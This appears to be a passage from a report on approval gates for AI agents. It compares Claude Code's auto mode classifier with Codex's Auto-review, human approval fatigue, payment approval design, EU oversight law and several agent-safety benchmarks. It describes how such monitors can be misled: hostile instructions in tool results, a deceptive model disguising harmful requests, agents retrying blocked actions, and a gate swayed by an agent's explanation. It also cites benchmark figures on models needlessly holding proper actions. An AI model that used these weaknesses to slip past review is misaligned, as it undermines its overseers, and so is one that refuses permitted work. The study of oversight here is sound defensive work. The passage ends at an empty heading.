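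If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them at the published rates, along with 40 harmless ones. In coding, the needless blocks do little harm because the agent is told why an action was blocked and usually finds another way.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of Claude's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out what Claude writes about its actions so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far.

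The drawback is that the classifier often can't check where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the evidence about the bank account is in the invoice and the contract, which reach the agent as tool results. A classifier with this input would see only the request and a payment to some account number. Other software has to supply the missing facts. For example, before Claude Code runs a command that could discard a developer's unsaved changes, it now checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. A company can also attach facts from its own systems, such as the date a supplier's bank account last changed.

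In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the current documentation, a user's approval has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. It covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing approval.

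Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes hard denials, which a user cannot override in auto mode. They cover acts such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A user can lift a soft denial by asking for the exact action. A developer's exceptions can also override a company's soft denials, so the company should put firm prohibitions in deny rules that only its administrators can change.

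If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions by hand. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do, or a classifier that lacks information about the company's systems. During an overnight run, nobody may be available to approve actions. The March version ended such runs at the limit, but the current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

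### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish the rules on when an agent must ask for permission from a boundary like this, which the operating system enforces even if the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A separate agent, Auto-review, answers requests to cross the boundary that would otherwise go to the user.

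Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

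In a sample of internal work from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests. This shows that it rarely blocks requests, but not whether its approvals were right, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases, where Auto-review denied 90.3% of requests in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data the user hadn't meant to share or by weakening security. If it did equally well on real requests and all seven of its denials in the sample were correct, it would have approved slightly less than one dangerous action among the sample's 10,000.

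OpenAI generated its test cases, whereas Anthropic collected 52 from real sessions. Either set could be harder, so the 90.3% and 83% figures don't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer.

The two designs also use different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. The reviewer could therefore compare a payment with the contract that the agent read, which auto mode's classifier can't do unless other software supplies the contract terms. But the reviewer also has to read documents that an attacker may have written. For payments, a third design may be safer, in which ordinary software fetches the account number and purchase order from the company's own records and gives the reviewer only those facts.

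When Auto-review denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. The agent's current turn ends after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of the exact action. Auto-review reviews the retry too, and still denies some actions that the user has approved.

### What the makers say about the limits

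Both sets of figures come from the developers and concern coding, mostly by their own staff. The figures also describe older versions of both tools. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Auto-review used GPT-5.4 in April, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer around the start of August. A company that wants to use either tool for payments or filings would have to measure its errors on those tasks.

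OpenAI states that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In OpenAI's own tests, it approved some commands it should have refused. Auto-review never receives actions inside the sandbox, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore call for other monitoring as well.

Anthropic reports that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its March article explains that auto mode's classifier is an improvement on approving every action without reading it, but may be worse than checking each one carefully. A company can follow this advice and still use auto mode by adding a rule that always sends production changes to a person, because Claude Code applies such rules before the classifier. The rule has to match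 every form of the command, not just the usual wording.

### Pausing and resuming safely

When an action goes to a person for approval, hours may pass between proposal and execution. Suppose that on Monday an agent proposes to pay invoice 4711, for €48,000, to a supplier's Dutch account. On Tuesday, a clerk phones the supplier, confirms the account and approves the payment, which runs on Wednesday.

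The approval for a payment has to specify both the account number and the amount. If the saved call identifies the payee only as "supplier 312", the payment system looks up the account when the call runs. Someone who changes the supplier's record between approval and payment can then redirect the money, even though the saved call is unchanged and the log still contains a valid approval. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the saved snapshot includes such looked-up details along with the parameters. If the approval covers only "invoice 4711" and the agent can still edit the amount, a misplaced decimal point could turn €48,000 into €480,000 after the clerk has checked it.

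A complete approval for this payment could contain the following.

| Part of the approval | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action and account | Transfer to the Dutch account, with its full number | The money goes to an account that someone entered later |
| Amount and currency | €48,000 | The agent pays more than the clerk agreed to |
| Purpose | Invoice 4711 | The agent uses the approval for another invoice |
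| Approver | The clerk, who may approve up to €50,000 | Someone without authority releases the money |
| Expiry | Wednesday, 6 p.m. | The payment runs weeks later, when the facts have changed |
| Number of uses | One | A retry pays the supplier twice |
| Conditions to recheck | Invoice unpaid, supplier not blocked, account unchanged | The payment runs although its basis has gone |

Software can enforce the fixed parts with a hash, a short code computed from the details of the action. Changing a single digit of the amount almost certainly changes the code. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how agents access tools, uses this method for high-risk actions that run automatically. The server computes a hash during a preliminary check and refuses the action if the hash doesn't match at execution. Claude Code can similarly deny an action if another program changes it after a review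 on Anthropic's servers.

A hash can't show whether circumstances have changed since the approval. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of a company that blocks a vendor after someone has approved a payment to it. The call is still identical, but the approval no longer applies. They therefore tie each approval to the state of the task when the approver gave it, and a relevant change to that state cancels the approval. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, the system repeats the whole decision with current facts when an approval arrives.

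Security researchers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in agents with 66 tasks. Three defenses used together reduced the share of agent runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026): rewriting prompts, monitoring the sequence of tool calls, and merging a check with the action that follows it. A payment system can do better by checking the invoice, the supplier and the account and sending the payment in a single operation, instead of leaving the order of steps to the agent. Once the call leaves the company's system, a point that Tallam calls the action commit, the gate can only try to compensate for a mistake.

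A single-use approval also prevents duplicate payments. If the bank accepts the €48,000 transfer but its reply gets lost, the agent may assume the payment failed and send it again. Zhang and colleagues' system marks the approval as used before it sends anything, and the approval stays used even if the system then crashes. The payment request can also carry a unique number, so if the bank receives the request twice, it returns the first result without paying again. If nobody can tell whether the money left, the gate should hold the payment and everything that depends on it until someone has checked with the bank.

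Even an exact call can have effects that nobody approved. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a database marks the invoice as paid and automatically adds a notification that the approval didn't cover. Their system keeps the changes provisional, compares them with the approved result and makes them permanent only if the two match. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one they tried. They chose the faults themselves, so the tests don't show how the system would handle unexpected ones. The system gives less protection for a bank transfer, because the company can't keep a transfer provisional, but the system can still stop later steps that rely on a wrong result.

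If a recheck fails, the gate should send the clerk a new request rather than renew the approval by itself. The request should show what has changed since Tuesday, such as the supplier's account number, so the clerk knows which check to repeat.

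## Making the human review effective

Human approval reduces risk only if the approver would refuse a wrong action, and people who get many requests tend to stop reading them. A company therefore has to send fewer requests, give each approver a specific fact to check, and make it easy to refuse.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a request to approve a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, a model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

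Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester, rather than the classifier alone, would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

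In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful reviewer could have the same approval rate if almost all the prompts were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Many of them probably want a different design rather than see the plan as dangerous, but people still seem to engage more with a description of the whole job than with a single command.

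Other users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

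The 13.6% figure should not be applied to a bank's payment approvers. Anthropic ran the study, and the result favours its product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A payment approver could lose their job over a bad approval, and can check a contract or phone a supplier. But a clerk who has seen no fraud for two years may be less alert than a tester who knows someone is watching.

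### Evidence from professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: people follow incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Professionals can also fail to catch unfair AI advice. In an experiment with 1,411 participants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had bankers and human resources staff in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. Discrimination is hard to see in a single application, so the participants may have lacked the evidence to object.

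*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that many studies that found strong automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. However, in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five experts accepted a drone's false conclusion that a person was in the scene, and explanations made the bias worse.

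De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decided which calls to investigate with the help of a computed risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes this to the staff's autonomy. The staff also had information from the call itself that didn't come from the score.

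Comparable measurements for payment approvers or fraud analysts seem to be scarce. The cost calculation in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses an assumed value for the share of fraud that reviewers catch. A bank that wants a measured value has to test its own staff.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, describes one trading-floor failure in detail. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

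The trader had checked the basket's value in a field that multiplies the number of units by a price. But the price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. The check failed because the displayed value was calculated from the same wrong entry.

Automatic blocks stopped much of the basket, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and the bank lost $48 million. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

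### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, sending them more actions to review can increase the number of dangerous actions that get through. Turan explores this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

Turan had a language model play three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement on which actions were risky was κ = 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less, but a company should expect two approvers to treat the same request differently unless it writes down what they should refuse.

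The simulation then assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests (their capacity). Accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Requests before the reviewer gets worse | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the gate escalates everything |
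|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. Turan acknowledges that the finding that escalating everything is less safe follows from that assumption. The 64% figure is also not a target for other companies, because Turan labelled about two-thirds of the test actions as needing approval or a block, whereas most of an accounts department's payments are routine.

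Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, which supports the direction of the curve, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. If a company's reviewers are that weak at the start, it will have to change the requests as well as send fewer of them.

### What a request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the content of an approval request affects the decision to approve it. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary.

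They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
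| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen listed raw invoice rows as the attachment's source and linked this to the logged steps. Software recorded those steps, so the listed source did not depend on the agent's account of its work.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts may have helped further, but the data fit anything from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two most detailed screens worked equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which probably kept them more alert than a clerk who sees one harmful request a year.

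The same principles apply to the €48,000 invoice with the new bank account. A bad approval request for this payment might read:

> A payment of €48,000 to supplier 312 for invoice 4711 needs your approval. The agent has verified the supplier's details and rates this payment as low risk. Approve or reject?

The clerk can't tell from this that the account is new. "Verified" could mean that the agent compared the account number with the email that supplied it. A better request for the same payment would contain the following.

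| Part of the request | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €48,000 to Hendriks Tools for invoice 4711, once |
| Reason for the hold | The supplier's bank account changed last Thursday after an email, and the company has never paid into the new account |
| Facts from company records | The purchase order matches, the warehouse received the goods, and the invoice is unpaid |
| Open question | Did Hendriks Tools ask for this change? |
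| Check | Call the number in the signed contract, ask for the new account number and type it in here |
| Loss if wrong | Probably the full €48,000, and any later payments to the same account |
| Choices | Approve, reject, report suspected fraud, or pass to the treasurer |
| If you don't answer | The request goes to your deputy at 3 p.m. tomorrow, and the payment stays on hold |

The request doesn't show the new account number until the clerk has typed in the number the supplier gave on the call. The software then compares the two numbers and displays the full payment for approval. A clerk who skips the call can't complete the form just by clicking, although a dishonest one could still copy the number from the email.

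This also avoids the Citigroup trader's mistake, because the number comes from the supplier, not from the record that may be wrong. For other actions, the independent fact is different. A lawyer can open the cited case in a court database, and an engineer can look up when an application last wrote to a disk.

AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, which can help them find an error, but a fluent explanation can also persuade them to accept one. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it. The request can therefore show the agent's reasoning after the clerk has decided, with a link from each claim to its source document.

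### Who reviews, and how many requests

The reviewer must be able to recognise a wrong action, have access to the evidence, and have authority over actions of that type and amount. A junior clerk may know how to call a supplier but not whether a change to a loan agreement is normal.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for clearer guidelines on when to override the AI. A company can list the grounds for refusal in advance, such as "the supplier did not confirm the account". It should not penalize a clerk for a justified refusal, even if the payment was genuine. If managers measure only how quickly clerks clear the queue, clerks will learn to approve payments by default.

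*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an agent often has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. Someone who wants the result finds it harder to refuse an action, which is another reason to have someone other than the user approve large payments and changes to production systems.

No study gives a safe number of payment reviews per day. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study concerned quick decisions during a coding session, so it can't serve as a limit for reviews that require a phone call. A company can instead calculate a limit from the time a proper check takes. If a check takes six minutes and a clerk has three hours a day for approvals, the maximum is 30. Planning for 24 leaves time for difficult cases and suppliers who don't pick up. A clerk who approves a request in eight seconds can't have made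 the required call.

If there are too many requests, the company can raise a limit, write a narrower rule or hire more reviewers. It can also combine related requests, but must then include a summary that a person can judge. The Citigroup trader received 711 warnings in one window. One warning that the basket was worth more than 7,000 times the intended amount would have been more useful.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise signs of fatigue, and preserving their professional skills, though their position paper doesn't test these measures. The concern about skills dates back at least to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine does more, its operators get less practice and are less ready when it fails. If an agent handles every ordinary invoice, new clerks may never learn what an ordinary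 invoice looks like. Processing some invoices from start to finish each month would give them that experience.

### When nobody answers

An unanswered request should never count as an approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this principle in major agent platforms, where an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* distinguishes actions that an agent takes on its own, actions that proceed while an operator receives a notice, and actions that wait for approval. A notice is a weaker safeguard than an approval request because it helps only if someone reads it in time to undo the action. At Citigroup, a control team emailed the responsible desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The team got no reply and followed up four hours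 later.

Each request needs its own time limit, which the company can set by working backwards from when a delay would cause harm. For an invoice due in two weeks, the first reviewer can have a day and the deputy another. For a failed payment service, the on-call engineer may have five minutes. If neither the first reviewer nor the deputy responds in time, the action stays on hold and a manager receives an alert. Actions with a legal deadline need more deputies, because holding them can break the law.

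A deputy reviewer needs the same skills as the regular reviewer and enough time to do the work. On the day of the Citigroup trade, the team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it normally monitored clients' orders and was busy answering their questions about the falling market. The regular team was also short of staff, with one position vacant for a year. AWS advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue, which would reveal a shortage like this before an incident.

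### When a second approver helps

Suppose each of two approvers catches 80% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, they catch only 80%, and the company pays for two reviews. They may catch even less than that, because the first approver may check less carefully knowing that a second will follow.

By the cost formula, even a good second review is worthwhile only for large or risky payments. If 1 in 100 changed accounts is fraudulent and each approver catches 80% of the fraud that reaches them, a second approver prevents an expected loss of about €77 on a €48,000 payment, but only €8 on a €5,000 payment. If a review costs €20, only the larger payment justifies a second one.

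Citibank required three people to approve a large transfer in August 2020. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them the principal of the loan, almost $900 million in total. The trial court found that all three employees thought changing one setting in the payment software would keep the principal inside the bank, when the software required changing three. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that some lenders kept about $500 million and that Citibank won the dispute only on appeal in September 2022.

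A fourth person checking the same settings might well have made the same mistake, but someone who compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due could have seen that the total was more than 100 times too high. Two approvers therefore help most when they check different things. For the supplier's new account, one could call the supplier and the other could compare the invoice with the contract and the delivery. The second approver should record a decision before seeing the first approver's.

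### What counts as human oversight in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The article protects individuals, so it doesn't cover a payment from one company to another.

According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human review is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only the agent's recommendation and accepts it every time would not meet this standard.

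The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case involved two separate companies, and the Court didn't say how often a reviewer has to disagree. But the ruling is a warning to any company whose staff routinely follow an agent's recommendations about people.

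Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions when a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A review after the decision can therefore satisfy the law in some cases. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published.

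Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

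These duties do not apply yet because a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. Annex III includes credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review notes, but an agent that only pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a bank can't wait until 2027 to make its loan reviews meaningful.

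### Whether reviewer models should replace human approval

Besides the 89% catch rate, supporters of reviewer models can point out that the classifier's performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect, because a model graded the sessions and users may choose different modes for different work, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

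Software can also enforce a user's restrictions without human approval. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their approval screen as an automatic gate. One agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without the gate and in 6 with it. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100. Supporters of reviewer models can also argue that the alternative is often no review at all, because people may switch off constant prompts.

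The best argument for keeping human reviewers is that these tests didn't let them do what people do best, since Anthropic's testers had only the text of a command to judge. A clerk who phones the supplier learns a fact that a model couldn't find in the company's files, however well it read them. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, also considers human judgement indispensable in lending, especially in ambiguous cases.

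Reviewer models can also share the weaknesses of the people they replace. *Trusting the Tool* finds that language models that look for security flaws in code also defer to the output of other software. If a company uses one model to review every payment, a blind spot in that model affects all of them, whereas ten clerks are less likely to all make the same mistake.

The two arguments mostly concern different actions. The case for the reviewer model is stronger for routine commands where all the evidence is already in the data, and adding a tired person's review there helps little. A changed bank account still needs the clerk's call, and a decision that the law reserves for a person still needs that person, however accurate the model is.

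Payments between these extremes, such as large transfers to established accounts, are harder to assign to either clerks or a reviewer model. Turan notes that bank fraud is usually discovered eventually, so a bank can compare the clerks' and the model's decisions with what was later found, and use whichever was right more often.

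## Testing the gate and moving its limits

A company can't predict from published scores how well its own gate will work, because every score depends on the test cases used. The 2026 benchmarks do show which errors to look for. Models that judged a described action with complete evidence mostly erred by holding too many actions, while agents that had to find the evidence themselves often acted too early. A company has to measure both errors on its own payments, filings or system changes before it relies on the gate.

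### Errors when the evidence is complete

SteerBench-Work, the source of the two debt notices, contains 106 scenarios, each with a proposed action. Serdar and Mertayak labelled 56 of the actions as ones that should run and 50 as ones that should wait, so the models had nearly as many chances to hold an action needlessly as to allow one wrongly. They ran each scenario five times on each of 30 combinations of model and setting and counted the majority answer. Across all combinations, the models held 471 of the 1,677 actions that should have run (28.1%) and allowed 15 of the 1,500 that should have waited (1.0%).

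The models answered correctly 98.5% of the time on famous incidents, such as Knight Capital's faulty trading software. They answered correctly only 63.8% of the time on 13 other scenarios that resemble a famous incident but contain evidence that makes the action proper. In one of these, a lender wants to raise a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks, and all 30 combinations held the increase.

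The rate of needless holds ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, both without extended reasoning. More reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's rate to 44.6% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 14.3% to 30.4%.

Some models also changed their answers between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's majority answer was right in 93.4% of scenarios, but all five of its answers were right in only 79.2%. A gate normally asks the model once, so a company should run each test case several times and count every wrong answer.

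### Disputed labels and unequal difficulty

The 28.1% figure depends on who decides which actions are proper. Three human raters also labelled the scenarios, and their majority label matched Serdar and Mertayak's in 87.7% of cases. With the raters' labels, needless holds rise to 41.1% and unsafe allows fall to 0.36%. The gap between the famous incidents and their reversed versions shrinks from about 35 percentage points to about 4. Models hold too many actions under both sets of labels, but the evidence that famous incidents mislead them is much weaker under the raters' labels.

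The credit-limit case may be mislabeled. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that this scenario and a similar one about hiring may leave out ordinary business conditions, in which case a careful clerk might hold them too. Without these two scenarios, the rate of needless holds is 25.5%.

A fault in the test software affected 17 scenarios, including these two. The software searched the text for risky terms and sometimes added an unintended warning, for example when an audit tool's name contained the word "score". Leaving out all 17 lowers needless holds to 19.4% and raises unsafe allows to 1.25%.

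The proper actions may also have been harder to judge than the improper ones. Serdar and Mertayak wrote 51 of the 56 proper actions to tempt a model into a needless hold, whereas many of the improper ones are plainly dangerous. They had no difficulty ratings to compare the two sets. The results come from one prompt and from models available by 8 June 2026, so they don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

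### Judging an action and carrying it out

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested those two models and three others on SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases. Each model ran in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), which made ten combinations. In 86 cases, the model judged a ready-made proposal as allow, block or defer, and the combinations were right 77.9% to 97.7% of the time. In the other 570, an agent had to look up the facts and then either act or not act. Over all 656 cases, the combinations got only 37.7% to 67.2% fully right.

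The agents had most of their difficulty gathering evidence before they acted. When they acted in tasks that required a single action, they did so before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of runs. When an agent had all the evidence before it first acted, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations. For a payment, this means the agent usually filled in the form correctly but often hadn't finished checking whether it should pay.

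Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases and ran three of the combinations again. The agents still acted in about half the runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. When the requester claimed to have checked the missing record, agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. A company's tests should therefore include cases in which a record is missing and the requester says nothing about it, because a suspicious claim may make the agent more cautious.

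Lin and colleagues report their main results by type of task rather than by domain, but they also describe one run from each of the six domains. Five of these runs failed. In one of the 144 legal and financial cases, Claude Opus 5 submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline reminder. The test software then did not close the filing because it found no record that the agent had read the required legal rule. In one of the 109 infrastructure cases, GPT-5.6 Sol turned on diagnostic logging in production. It then entered a change number instead of the service's name in the follow-up check, so the change took effect without that check.

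Not all of these failures are dangerous. In one customer-service case, Claude investigated fully and was right to refuse a refund, but the case counted as a failure because Claude reported "block" where the answer key had "defer". The scores measure complete and correct work, so a company can't treat them as rates of harm.

A separate gate may avoid some of these errors because it receives a finished proposal. On the same 100 cases, three combinations judged finished proposals with 95% to 99% accuracy but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks when they had to do all the work. In another comparison, models received a finished proposal in both conditions but had to find the evidence themselves in only one. Seven combinations did 5 to 22 percentage points worse when they had to find the evidence, and the eighth did better.

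Automatic evidence collection may help too. When software gathered the relevant records before the agent acted, all ten combinations improved, by 0.3 to 16.2 percentage points. Letting the agent choose its own searches helped one model considerably but made several others worse.

### Why studies of vague instructions find the opposite error

On UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on operations tasks with vague requests, agents crossed a boundary in more than half of the runs in which they acted. This result isn't directly comparable to the 1.0% of unsafe allows on SteerBench-Work, because the two tests give the model different information. SteerBench-Work provides enough evidence to decide correctly, and models that err typically ignore it. In UnderSpecBench, the typical error is to guess missing details, such as the exact target. Its agents also had to carry out the work.

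Two other benchmarks that Serdar and Mertayak describe also leave information out. HiL-Bench tests whether agents that write software or database queries ask for missing facts, and it penalises both unnecessary questions and silent guesses. Training on its score improved the agents' questions and the share of tasks they completed. AmPermBench tests Claude Code's auto mode with 128 prompts that involve 253 changes. It reports both dangerous actions that went through and safe actions that were blocked, with more emphasis on the dangerous ones. However, its prompts leave the authorisation unclear, so the agent may have needed to ask about some of the blocked "safe" actions.

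The same model can therefore hold too many actions for approval in one department and too few in another. An accounts department that attaches the contract, the purchase order and the account history to every request should look mainly for needless holds. An operations team whose engineers write "clean up the old volumes" should first make the software find the exact volume, then test whether the gate catches wrong targets.

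### Consistent answers that are wrong

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested gates that give one of three answers to actions proposed by an agent in a simulated bank. The gate should block an action if the evidence rules it out, return "review" if required evidence is missing, and otherwise allow it. Despite its name, "review" doesn't send the action to a person. Both "block" and "review" stop the action and send the agent the same general message, and the agent may then make up to two more proposals.

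Two gates each judged 108 invented situations three times. One used a general language model and the other a specialised classifier that picks from fixed categories.

| | Language model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the written rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Average agreement among the three answers | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Situations with the same wrong answer three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
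| Blocked although the rule permitted it | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The classifier was more consistent but less accurate, so a company that tested only whether its gate gives the same answer each time would have chosen the classifier.

In one referral case, the agent's explanation also seemed to affect the classifier's decisions. The offer had expired, but the classifier allowed the referral in 18 of 20 requests that included the explanation and in 1 of 20 without it. This is weak evidence, because the requests also differed in length and all came from one task. A company can test its own gate by removing the agent's explanation from a few hundred requests and comparing the gate's decisions with and without it.

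### What base rates do

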